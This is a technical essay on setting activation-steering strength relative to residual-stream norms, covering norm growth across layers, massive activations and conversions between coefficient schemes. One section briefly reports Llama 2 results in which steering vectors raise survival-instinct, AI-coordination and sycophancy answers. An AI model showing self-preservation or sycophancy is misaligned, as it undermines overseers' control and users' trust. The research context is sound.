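# Normalizing Steering Coefficients to Residual Stream Activation Norms

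## How steering works and what the coefficient measures

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. While the model runs, code adds a list of numbers, called the steering vector, to its internal activations. Depending on the vector, this can make the text more cautious, more flattering, or formatted as a bulleted list. A number called the coefficient multiplies the vector before it is added, which sets the strength of the steering. If the coefficient is too small, the text doesn't visibly change, and if it is too large, the model repeats itself or produces gibberish.

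The usable range of steering strengths depends on the size of the activations, which varies across layers and models. Adding a vector of length 10 drastically changes an activation of length 20 but barely changes one of length 1,000. Some researchers therefore measure strength relative to activation size, or specify where the activation should end up. Experiments are needed to show whether either method lets the same setting work across layers and models, and the answer depends partly on what each kind of coefficient measures.

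### The residual stream and the steering vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector, typically of several thousand numbers, and every layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's starting vector, or embedding, and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer contains two sublayers, attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Anything added to the stream at layer 13, for example, stays in the sum and reaches every later layer, unless a later layer's output cancels it.

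A steering vector usually comes from a subtraction. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took multiple-choice questions and made two versions of each, one ending in the answer letter that shows a behavior such as sycophancy, the other in the letter that shows its opposite. They recorded the residual stream at the answer letter, at a chosen layer, and averaged the differences over all the pairs. Both versions contain the same question, so its topic and wording should cancel and leave mostly the behavior. With μ₊ for the mean activation over the positive examples and μ₋ for the mean over the negative ones, the steering vector is

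v = μ₊ − μ₋

To steer, they added a multiple of v to the residual stream at one layer, at every token position after the user's prompt.

The recipe for computing v varies between papers. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, paired plain requests, such as one for facts about Lionel Messi, with the same requests plus an instruction to answer in valid JSON, and compared activations at the last token of the input. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, generated 500 texts that express a concept and 500 that serve as contrast, and averaged activations over all the tokens in each text. Such choices can change both the direction of v and its length ‖v‖, which is the distance between the two means. The length varies across behaviors and layers even with one recipe,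 so Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, rescaled all the vectors at a layer to their average length. Dividing v by its own length also removes the differences between layers, because the result, u = v/‖v‖, always has length one and keeps only the direction.

### Three ways to set the strength

Let h denote the activation of one token at the steered layer. Its projection onto u is the dot product h·u, which measures how far h already points along u.

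A fixed multiplier adds the same vector everywhere:

h + a·v, or h + a·u

The coefficients in a·v and a·u have different units. In a·v, the unit is the gap between the two means, so a = 1 moves an average negative example as far along u as an average positive one. In a·u, the coefficient is a length in the model's own activation units, whose scale varies greatly between models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) takes its directions from sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break activations into many directions. Its coefficients ran up to ±1,000 in a Qwen model (Alibaba's family), ±400 in a Gemma model (Google's) and ±10 in a Llama model (Meta's), because the mean norms at the steered layers were about 1,577, 772 and 35. Dividing the three limits by those norms gives 0.63, 0.52 and 0.29, a much narrower spread.

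That division is the idea behind setting strength as a fraction of the norm:

h + c·N·u

N can be the average activation norm at the layer, or the norm ‖h‖ of the activation at the token that receives the vector. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) averages the norm over a large dataset and reports all its steering strengths relative to that average. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis et al., 2026) uses ‖h‖.

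A target projection t fixes the end point:

h + (t − h·u)·u

The dot product of this expression with u is t for any h, and the part of h perpendicular to u doesn't change. Stolfo and colleagues used this rule for format instructions, setting t to the mean projection over inputs that contain the instruction. For an average input without the instruction, t − h·u equals ‖v‖, so the rule adds v once, as a fixed multiplier of 1 would. It adds more to a token that starts far from the target and less to one that starts close to it.

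Every scheme adds some length along u, which makes it easy to convert between schemes. Below, p is the starting projection h·u, and a minus sign means steering away from the concept.

| Setting | Length added | Equivalent multiplier on v | Relative strength | Projection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, applied to v | a‖v‖ | a | a‖v‖/N | p + a‖v‖ |
| a, applied to u | a | a/‖v‖ | a/N | p + a |
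| fraction c | cN | cN/‖v‖ | c | p + cN |
| target t | t − p | (t − p)/‖v‖ | (t − p)/N | t |

Converting a multiplier to a fraction of the layer's mean norm requires one measured number, N. At one layer of one model, the two describe the same intervention, so no experiment confined to that layer could distinguish them. They differ only when someone applies the setting to another layer or model and must choose which number to hold fixed. Converting to a target projection is exact for one token but holds only on average for a text, because p changes from token to token. The same is true of converting to a fraction of each token's own norm.

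### A worked example

If an activation has norm 20 and a projection of 2 onto u, and the steering vector v has length 4, then a multiplier of 2 adds 8 units along u. The same step can be described as a multiplier of 8 on u, a relative strength of 8/20 = 0.4, or a target projection of 10. If 2 is the average projection of the negative examples, the positive examples average 6, because the length of v is the gap between the two means. A multiplier of 2 therefore moves the activation 4 units past the positive mean.

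Norms usually grow with depth, so suppose the activation at a later layer has norm 60. If the vector still has length 4, a multiplier of 2 still adds 8 units, but the relative strength is now 8/60, or 0.13. Keeping it at 0.4 would take 24 units, a multiplier of 6. A target projection must also be measured again at each layer, because a projection is a length. If the later activation points in the same direction as the earlier one, its projection is already 6, so a target of 10 adds only 4 units, a relative strength of 0.07.

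The example slightly overstates the problem with multipliers on v. Researchers normally rebuild the vector at each layer, and a rebuilt vector may be longer where activations are larger, which would partly correct for the difference. A multiplier on u has no such correction. If the length of v had grown to 12, a multiplier of 2 would have added 24 units and restored the 0.4 without any change to the multiplier. How closely the vector's length tracks the activation norm has to be measured. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found that in the Qwen3 models the length of the raw vector ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the activation norm, with no clean dependence on model size. The same multiplier could therefore be more than twice as strong, relative to the activations, in one model as in another.

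### Why relative size should matter

The case for measuring strength against the norm rests on a step that most transformers perform before each sublayer. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the standard layer. In slightly different letters:

x = Attention(Norm(h))

y = MLP(Norm(h + x))

next h = h + x + y

The sublayers never receive h itself, only Norm(h). The original version of this step is layer normalization, or LayerNorm; most recent models use a simpler relative, RMSNorm. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, RMSNorm is

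Norm(h) = g ⊙ √d · h/‖h‖

where d is the number of entries in h, g is a list of learned gains, one per entry, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. (LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries first.) Because the formula divides by ‖h‖, doubling h leaves the result unchanged.

Now add a length s along u. Dividing top and bottom by the original norm gives

Norm(h + s·u) = g ⊙ √d · (e + r·u)/‖e + r·u‖, with e = h/‖h‖ and r = s/‖h‖

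The size of h cancels, leaving its direction e and the ratio r, which is the steering strength relative to the token's own norm. In the worked example, the cosine between activation and steering direction starts at 0.10. Adding 8 units at norm 20 raises it to 0.45, as does adding 24 units at norm 60 from the same starting direction. Adding only 8 units at norm 60 raises it to 0.23. Apart from the gains, the next sublayer gets the same input in the two cases with r = 0.4.

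The formula also shows the effect of raising the coefficient without limit. As r grows, e matters less, and the normalized input approaches Norm(u). Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved the corresponding result for a whole transformer steered at every token position: at very large coefficients, the output depends only on the steering vector and not on the prompt. Whether a coefficient is large in this sense depends on the size of the activation being steered.

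One gap in this argument is that the gains g differ between layers. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, examined 16 pre-trained models from nine families and found that g grows and rotates with depth. Two layers can therefore receive the same e and the same r and still pass different inputs to their sublayers, particularly if u lies along entries that one layer's gains shrink. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) may show an example of this. It reports that in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for mathematics, steering vectors at layers 23 and 24 did worse than their neighbors, and that inserting the vector just after the next layer's normalization largely restored performance. It seems unlikely that those vectors were simply too short, because they were trained and training could have made them longer.

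Whether an activation's raw size reaches a sublayer depends on the architecture. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalizes each sublayer's output instead of its input, so the raw size does reach the sublayer. Gemma 2 normalizes both, so the raw size does not reach the sublayer, and the output normalization also controls how much the sublayer adds back to the residual stream.

The ratio r describes the added vector's relative size only at the input to the next sublayer, but the vector passes through many more. Csordás and colleagues point out that as the residual stream grows, a contribution of a given size changes its direction less. A steering vector added early is diluted in the same way. A vector of norm 8 has 0.4 times the norm of a stream at 20, but only 0.13 times if the stream grows to 60 some layers later and nothing has reinforced the addition. Vectors added at layers 10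 and 25 with the same r therefore have different relative strengths by layer 26.

Later layers may also partly cancel the steering vector. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers in five of seven model families write partly opposing vectors, with an average cosine of about −0.2, and that a layer's correction scales with the strength of the preceding contribution. They suggest this helps explain why steering requires such large coefficients. This is plausible, but the correction may work differently on a steering vector, which is not a layer's own output. Even without these complications, equal inputs would not guarantee equal results, because layers process their inputs differently.

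### What it means for a setting to transfer

For the same model and text, the activation norm, the steering vector and the learned gains differ between layers. Expressing the steering coefficient as a fraction of each layer's mean activation norm corrects for the difference in norm.

Reusing a coefficient across prompts and tokens is a different problem, because the layer, the vector and the layer's mean norm stay fixed while each token's own norm and starting projection vary. Setting the coefficient as a fraction of the layer's mean norm doesn't correct for this, since at a single layer it adds the same length to every token, just as a fixed multiplier does. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) observe in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* that a fixed addition leaves different tokens at different angles to the steering direction. In the Qwen model of *Steering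 grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, the mean norm of 1,577 was measured on the prompt, while the tokens of the model's completions averaged only about 840. A coefficient of 1,000 therefore appeared to have a relative strength of 0.63, but its relative strength on the completion tokens was about 1.2.

Setting the coefficient as a fraction of each token's own norm would have corrected that error. Setting a target projection accounts for the other source of variation, the activation's initial projection onto the steering direction. Neither method is guaranteed to give the best strength for every prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved, in a simplified model of next-token prediction, that the coefficient at which a given token's probability peaks depends on the context. Their model has no normalization step, so this dependence would remain whatever norm-based units the coefficient was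 expressed in.

When researchers carry a setting from one model to another, the width of the residual stream, its typical norm, the number of layers, and the steering vector all change at once. They usually rebuild the vector from the new model's activations. They also need to translate the choice of layer, for instance into a fraction of total depth.

Steering has an intended effect, such as more sycophantic answers or more replies in valid JSON, and it does damage, such as less fluent text or lower scores on unrelated tests. Raj measures the two separately and looks for the largest change in behavior that keeps the loss of accuracy on general benchmarks within a set limit. The same relative strength may not reproduce both the effect and the damage. For example, a relative strength of 0.4 might lower two models' accuracy equally but change the behavior of only one, if the direction has less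 effect on the other's output.

Theory also gives a reason to expect steering's intended effect and its damage to grow differently. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as the coefficient rises, while the increase in prediction error on ordinary text is proportional to the square of the coefficient when the coefficient is small. Their tests on eleven language models mostly matched both shapes. Doubling a small coefficient therefore roughly quadruples the damage, whereas the gain in the concept's probability depends on the model's starting point on the S-shaped curve. Rescaling the coefficient to align two models' damage curves may not align their effect curves.

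## How activation norms grow with depth in GPT-2 XL, Llama, Qwen and Gemma

In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, the norm of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer. In 2023, two researchers ran dozens of prompts through the model and plotted the norms at each layer. From layer 5 to layer 41, the norms rose in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the growth was exponential. The researchers left the first token, which marks the beginning of the text, out of their averages because its norm rose sharply in the early layers and then followed a different course.

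The norm grows by a factor of 1.045³⁶, or about 4.9, over those 36 layers, so the relative strength of a fixed-length vector added along u falls by the same factor. A coefficient on u that gives a relative strength of 0.5 at layer 5 gives only 0.10 at layer 41.

### Why norms grow

The growth could come from features accumulating in the residual stream, or from weights that make later layers produce larger outputs regardless of their input. To find out, the two researchers first examined the attention weights. The matrices that turn a head's input into its output grew with depth at about the same rate as the real attention outputs. For the MLPs, they fed random vectors of the same standard size into every layer. The outputs still grew exponentially between layers 30 and 43, at the rate seen on real text. Much of the growth therefore seems to come from the weights.

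The match was imperfect. Random inputs produced much larger outputs than real text, and none of the individual MLP weight matrices grew at the expected rate. However, the fraction of active MLP neurons rose exponentially between about layers 5 and 20.

The researchers favored an explanation based on normalization, though they called it a guess. To delete an old feature v, a layer would have to write −v at the right length, but its normalized input doesn't directly show how long v is. Making each layer's output about 4.5% larger than the last is easier, and it shrinks old features relative to new ones. The researchers also found that the norm falls with depth in some models from the research group EleutherAI, so some models can apparently predict the scale well enough to cancel old features.

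*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) makes a similar argument with a short calculation. If L layers each add an independent vector of length one, the sum has a norm of about √L, so the next layer needs an output of about that length to overwrite it. Long outputs also do little harm in the forward pass, because the next sublayer normalizes its input. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) likewise describes residual magnitude as nearly harmless there, though it does affect gradients during training.

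Srivastava and Kanan instead think the growth gives each layer information about its depth in the network. When they gave models with 1.3 billion parameters a learned schedule for scaling each layer's input and output, the variance of the residual stream rose to 4 to 100 times that of the original design. This is some evidence that growth is useful, but it would also fit the overwriting explanation. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) treats the growth as a defect that gives layers unequal influence, and proposes removing the part of each layer's output that is parallel to the stream.

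### Linear or exponential growth

If a layer adds an output o to the stream h, the new norm is given by

‖h + o‖² = ‖h‖² + 2h·o + ‖o‖²

If the outputs have constant length, the norm grows with the square root of depth when they are perpendicular to the stream and linearly when they point along it. For the norm to grow exponentially, the outputs must grow in proportion to it. At 4.5% growth per layer, an output must have 4.5% of the stream's norm if it points exactly along the stream, or 30% if it is perpendicular. In GPT-2 XL, the outputs were too short to produce anything near the observed growth if they were perpendicular, so they must point partly along the stream.

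Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) also found evidence of such alignment. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, they compared sixteen models and concluded that the updates from different layers are correlated. But the alignment isn't constant. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the cosine between each layer's contribution and the stream changes abruptly around the middle of the network, so a single growth rate probably doesn't hold on both sides of that change.

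Measurements of newer models disagree about whether norms grow linearly or exponentially with depth. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, measured norms in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to choose a range of steering coefficients, using only the first few lines of *Moby Dick* as text. The average norm grew roughly linearly and was close to the layer number, so it was about 15 at layer 15. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, which introduces a method that rotates activations, recorded norms on harmful and harmless requests in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They report exponential growth in every model, with different patterns even within one family. Their models included Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so their description conflicts directly with Louapre's.

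*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) gives growth rates of 11% per layer for GPT-2 small, 8% for Gemma-2-2B and 33% for Qwen3-8B-Base. The Qwen rate can't hold for long, because it would multiply the norm by more than 4,000 in thirty layers, and the measured growth over all the layers analyzed was only 4.4 times. Norms in Qwen models may grow in bursts. For a Qwen model that also processes images, *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports mean norms rising from about 244 to 391 across layers 22 to 24, which is 27% per layer if the rise was steady. The steering vectors at those layers had lengths of 33 to 59. If they lengthened in step with the norm, they stayed at about 14% of it, and a fixed multiplier on v would have kept nearly the same relative strength. A fixed multiplier on u would have lost more than a third of its relative strength.

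Whether the norm grows linearly or exponentially hardly matters when estimating it between two measured layers. A straight line and an exponential that both pass through 15 at layer 15 and 30 at layer 30 never differ by more than about 6% in between. Extrapolating beyond the measured layers is riskier. If the norm equals the layer number, but someone measures it only at layers 10 and 15 and assumes exponential growth, they will see a 50% rise over five layers and predict 15 × 1.5³, or about 51, at layer 30, where the true value is 30. A coefficient meant to give a relative strength of 0.5 would then give 0.84. The same assumption causes an error of less than 2% when moving from layer 15 to layer 16, but a burst of growth like the one in Qwen could make even a single step unsafe. One pass through the model per text measures the norm at every layer, so there is little reason to extrapolate.

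Future models may not follow any of these curves. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that divides the residual stream by the square root of the number of sublayers accumulated so far, to stop its norm from growing.

### Spread within a layer

An average norm is a good yardstick only if most tokens are close to it. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, measures how close they are. Aparin and Gaintseva computed it at 75% of the depth of seven models, using ten kinds of text that ranged from news to computer code. They did so separately for the last token of each prompt, for all prompt tokens and for the tokens that the model generated:

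| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6% | 365% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8% | 140% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base model) | 9% | 126% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 9% | 150% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 8% | 221% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7% | 479% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 53% | 100% | 21% |

With a spread of 8%, a coefficient set to 0.5 of the mean norm gives relative strengths of 0.46 to 0.54 for tokens within one standard deviation of the mean, which is probably too small a difference to matter much. At Gemma's 53%, the range is 0.33 to 1.06, so the same setting could be mild on one prompt and overwhelming on the next. Gemma's generated tokens vary less, with a range of 0.41 to 0.63. Generated text isn't always this stable, since its spread in the base Llama model is 90%, about seven times that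 of the instruction-tuned version.

Aparin and Gaintseva attribute Gemma's wide spread to the extra normalization of each sublayer's output, but that can't be the whole explanation. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, 2026) measured the same statistic in eight models at the last token of 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In Gemma-2-2B, which has the same extra normalization, the spread was only 5% to 13% from layer 3 onward, while Aparin and Gaintseva reported 51% for Gemma-2-9B-it on TruthfulQA. The two papers roughly agree on Llama 3.1 8B, with 6% in one and 2% to 8% in the other.

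The extra normalization therefore cannot explain why the two Gemma results differ. The models differ in size, and the larger one is instruction-tuned. One paper measured at the end of a prompt, and the other at the end of an answer. The spread also varies with the kind of text, ranging for Gemma-2-9B-it from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers. In this model, a norm measured on one kind of text may be a poor estimate of the norm on another, even at the same layer.

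### The first token and massive activations

The very large spreads in the column for all prompt tokens come mostly from the start of the prompt. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token is an attention sink: later tokens direct much of their attention to it regardless of what it is. Its norm is also far larger than that of ordinary tokens, and one such token is enough to produce spreads like those in the table. For example, if one token in a hundred has a hundred times the norm of the rest, the coefficient of variation is 495%, and the mean is about twice the norm of an ordinary token.

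The large norm comes from a few enormous entries in the vector. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named them massive activations, using "activation" for a single entry. In one hidden state of LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry was 2,622 and the median magnitude was 0.2. The massive entries were always in the same two of the vector's 4,096 positions. They appeared abruptly at layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30.

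Massive activations appear on different tokens in different models. In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, they appear only on the first token. In LLaMA2-7B, they also appear on the first period or line break. In Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B, they appear on these tokens, other punctuation marks and some words with little meaning, such as "and".

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how the spikes form. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention reduces to the same fixed linear map in every prompt. That map pushes the token toward a particular direction, and an early MLP's output grows with the square of the token's alignment with that direction. In the Llama and Qwen models tested, over 98% of the vocabulary produced a spike when placed first. One or a few late sublayers then remove the spike by writing values of the opposite sign. A norm curve that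 includes the first token can therefore jump early, flatten out and drop near the end, even while the norms of ordinary tokens climb steadily.

Extra normalization makes the spikes smaller. In 7-billion-parameter models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained from scratch, normalizing each sublayer's output reduced the largest entry from 3,818 to 520 and left the attention sinks almost as strong. This may be why Gemma has the smallest spread over all prompt tokens in the table above, even though its spread at the last token is by far the largest.

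Steering the tokens that carry these spikes is risky because the model depends on the spikes. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four massive entries to zero in LLaMA2-7B, its average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%, and its predictions of ordinary text broke down completely. Setting the same entries to their average values changed almost nothing. A steering vector of ordinary length would hardly affect such a token. But a vector scaled to half of each token's own norm could be more than 1,000 units long at the first token of LLaMA2-7B, and would turn that token's activation well away from its usual direction. This may disrupt the model's predictions, so a rule based on each token's own norm should probably skip the first token.

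### How to estimate a layer's typical norm

In models with spikes, the mean norm over prompt tokens is a poor reference for steering strength because the spikes inflate it by an amount that depends on prompt length. Suppose ordinary tokens have a norm of 20 and the first token has a norm of 2,600. The mean is 149 for a prompt of 20 tokens, 46 for 100 tokens and 23 for 1,000 tokens, while the median is always 20. Someone who aimed for a relative strength of 0.5 and used the 100-token mean would add a vector of norm 23, or 1.15 times the norm of an ordinary token.

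This kind of error probably explains why the prompt's mean norm in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* was so far from the norm of the completion tokens in Qwen. The mean included every position, even the opening tokens of the chat template. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1,000 to an activation with the prompt's mean norm of 1,577 should increase the norm by a factor of 1.18. The measured factor was 1.57, close to the 1.56 predicted from the completion tokens' norm of 840.

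The best estimate of the activation norm comes from the tokens that will receive the vector, at the layer where the code adds it, on text similar to the intended use. If steering applies only to generated tokens, a plain mean over those tokens is usually fine because they exclude the prompt's first token. In most of the instruction-tuned models that Aparin and Gaintseva tested, the norms of generated tokens were also nearly constant across positions, so a short sample should be enough.

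If steering also applies to the prompt, a mean that excludes the first token works for models such as GPT-2, where only that token's norm spikes. The median is safer for unfamiliar models and for those in which punctuation or common words can spike too, because it doesn't require identifying those tokens first. A large gap between the mean and the median suggests that a few tokens dominate the mean.

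No type of average solves the problem when the norms of ordinary tokens vary widely, as they do at the ends of prompts in Gemma-2-9B-it. Setting the steering strength from each token's own norm is more consistent there.

### Dilution after the vector is added

The measured growth rates show how quickly later layers dilute a steering vector. If the vector has relative strength r at layer ℓ and no later layer amplifies it, its strength k layers later is

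r × (norm at layer ℓ) / (norm at layer ℓ + k)

If the residual stream norm grows 4.5% per layer, a steering vector's relative strength falls from 0.5 to 0.5/1.045²⁰, or about 0.21, after 20 layers. If the norm equals the layer number, as it roughly does in Louapre's measurement, the relative strength of a vector added at layer 10 falls from 0.5 to 0.17 by layer 30.

In GPT-2 XL, vectors added at layers 10 and 25 with the same relative strength of 0.5 would have relative strengths of about 0.13 and 0.25 by layer 41. Adding vectors of the same length would make their strengths equal at layer 41, but the earlier vector would start out almost twice as strong relative to the stream as the later one. The advantage of a fixed multiplier on u, in this simple calculation, is that it equalizes the strength that reaches the late layers, whereas using a fraction of the norm equalizes the strength at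 the start. Which matters more depends on where the model uses the vector.

An experiment on GPT-2 XL suggests that contributions from earlier sublayers fade in practice. A researcher let each sublayer read only what the previous k sublayers had written, then measured the model's error in predicting text. The error fell from nearly 9 at the smallest windows toward the normal 3.14 as k grew, most steeply between k = 10 and k = 25. Contributions from further back seemed to matter much less. The test somewhat exaggerates the fading, because a larger window also leaves more of the early layers unaffected.

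Steering vectors are also diluted in models whose norms stay flat by design. The rescaling described in *Beam Model Technical Report* shrinks everything already in the residual stream, including any steering vector, before later layers add more. A flat norm curve is therefore not evidence that a vector added early keeps its share of the stream.

The calculation leaves out how later layers respond to the vector. Taimeskhanov and colleagues split the effect of steering on the model's output scores into the contribution of the vector itself, which the residual stream carries to the end, and a remainder. Dilution describes only the vector's own contribution. If an early layer responds to the vector by adding related features to the stream, those features can keep growing with depth, and the behavior may change strongly even though the original vector has become a small part of the stream.

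## Fixed multipliers in contrastive activation addition

Steering with a fixed multiplier began with Activation Addition. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", through GPT-2 XL and subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's at a chosen layer. They multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the first few tokens of a user's prompt. When they added a wedding vector at the best layer, more than 90% of the model's continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

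The coefficients were found by trial and error, usually by searching between 3 and 20. In the successful examples, they range from 1 to 15, with no clear pattern by layer. At layer 23, a coefficient of 1 was enough for a vector made by contrasting the start of a conspiracy theory with blank text. At layer 24, the coefficient was 10 for a vector contrasting "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" with "The Eiffel Tower is in France". The second vector probably needed a larger coefficient because it was shorter before scaling, since two nearly identical sentences produce more similar activations than a sentence and a blank do.

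Turner and colleagues also found that, at layer 20, the difference between "Anger" and "Calm" was almost as long as the activations it was added to. The effective coefficient was 10, so the relative strength was nearly 10. In the sparse-autoencoder experiments described earlier, the largest coefficients had relative strengths between about 0.3 and 1.2. GPT-2 XL probably stayed coherent because the anger vector was added at only two token positions near the start of the prompt. It could affect later tokens through attention, but it wasn't added to their activations. A relative strength therefore can't be carried over from a method that steers a few tokens to one that steers all of them.

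In an early test of whether settings transfer between models, also in the same paper, Turner and colleagues reused five pairs of layer and coefficient from GPT-2 XL in the 13-billion-parameter version of the first Llama model. The two vectors at layer 6, for praise and love, still worked. The three at layers 15, 20 and 24 failed. The anger vector, for example, produced "a very lucky person". It is unclear from this test whether the coefficients caused the failures, because the layer numbers also stayed the same, although the Llama model has 40 layers and GPT-2 XL has 48.

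### Contrastive activation addition on Llama 2

Contrastive activation addition, the multiple-choice method from the first section, followed four months later. A single pair of prompts differs in many ways besides the intended one, and the method reduces the effect of these other differences by averaging over 290 to 1,000 pairs per behavior. It steers every token after the user's prompt.

The raw vectors for different behaviors had different lengths, so Panickssery and colleagues rescaled them to a common length before applying the multiplier. They let lengths vary across layers to keep the vector's natural size at each depth. To choose a layer, they tried multipliers of −1 and 1 at every layer of Llama 2 Chat. The effect peaked around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter one.

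The table below gives the probability of the answer that matches the behavior, averaged over 50 new questions per behavior, with steering at layer 13 in both models.

| Behavior | 7B: −1 | 7B: none | 7B: +1 | 13B: −1 | 13B: none | 13B: +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
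| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Steering vectors of equal length had different effects on different behaviors. In the 13B model, a multiplier of 1 raised the survival-instinct score by 0.28 and the refusal score by 0.08, and slightly lowered the sycophancy score. Moving the multiplier from −1 to 1 changed the score by 0.44 on average in the 7B model, but by only 0.26 in the 13B model. Layer 13 was the best layer only for the 7B model, which may explain part of the gap.

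For free-form answers, the published examples use multipliers of −2 and 2. At 2, the sycophancy vector made the 7B model praise a plan to eat only dessert, and at −2 the model advised against it. Human readers and GPT-4 both found that larger multipliers made the text worse, so the researchers limited the range.

Panickssery and colleagues report no significant damage to general knowledge, measured with MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects. That conclusion may be slightly too generous. They cut each question to two options, so guessing would score 0.50. The unsteered 13B model scored 0.63, and subtracting the hallucination vector lowered its score to 0.57, removing nearly half of its margin over guessing. They used only 570 questions, so some of the drop could be noise.

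Panickssery and colleagues searched for the best layer using the same multiplier at every layer, a weakness they acknowledge, since different layers may need different multipliers. If the vectors' norms grow more slowly from layer to layer than the residual stream's, as Turner and colleagues found for the anger vector in GPT-2 XL, later layers receive weaker steering and may look less suitable than they are.

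They also added the vector from layer 13 at other layers, and it had an even larger effect at some earlier ones. They concluded that the direction is general rather than specific to one layer. But norms are usually smaller at earlier layers, so the same vector was probably also stronger there relative to the residual stream. Norm growth is less likely to explain why the effect drops steeply around layer 17, because ordinary tokens' norms tend to grow gradually.

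### Raw, equalized and unit-length vectors

Papers often describe their vectors as "CAA vectors" without making clear how long they are. A coefficient of 1 can mean three different things:

| Vector | What a coefficient of 1 adds | What equal coefficients make equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | The gap between the two means | The number of gaps moved | The length added, and its size relative to the activations |
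| Equalized across behaviors at one layer | The common length at that layer | Length and relative strength across behaviors at that layer | The number of gaps moved, and relative strength at other layers |
| Unit length | One activation unit | The length added, everywhere | The number of gaps moved, and relative strength at other layers and in other models |

Suppose two behaviors have raw vectors of length 4 and 8 at the same layer, and a researcher rescales both to length 6. A multiplier of 1 then moves the first behavior by 1.5 gaps and the second by 0.75. With the raw vectors, the same multiplier would move each behavior by one gap, but the second addition would be twice as long as the first. With unit vectors, both additions would have length 1, which might be far too small to notice.

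None of the three makes effects equal, as the Llama 2 results show for equalized vectors. A model may respond much more strongly to a short vector in one direction than to a long vector in another.

### Unit vectors in Gemma and Qwen

Coefficients for unit vectors can be in the thousands. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vectors for roles such as "skeptic" and "judge" reduce sycophancy as well as a vector built for that purpose. The researchers rescaled every vector to length one and added it at a middle layer of Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. They tried coefficients of up to 5,000 in either direction in Gemma, but only up to 500 in Qwen because its activations were smaller at the steered layer.

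For the sycophancy vector, tuning gave a multiplier of −2,000 in Gemma and −200 in Qwen. These multipliers reduced the rate of sycophantic answers by 8.9 percentage points in Gemma, from about 60%, and by 20.9 points in Qwen, from 84%. Qwen's larger drop doesn't show that it was steered more strongly, because it started from a much higher rate.

Kelkar and colleagues arrived at the tenfold ratio by hand, setting each model's range after watching for the point at which it broke down, and they list this as a limitation. Their tests with random vectors suggest that steering at this ratio may not have disturbed the two models equally. At a coefficient of 2,000, ten random directions lowered Gemma's sycophancy measure, the log-odds of the sycophantic answer, by 0.15 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between directions. At 200, they lowered Qwen's by 0.76, with a standard deviation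 of 0.91. Qwen may have received a larger push relative to its activations, or it may be more sensitive to pushes of the same relative size.

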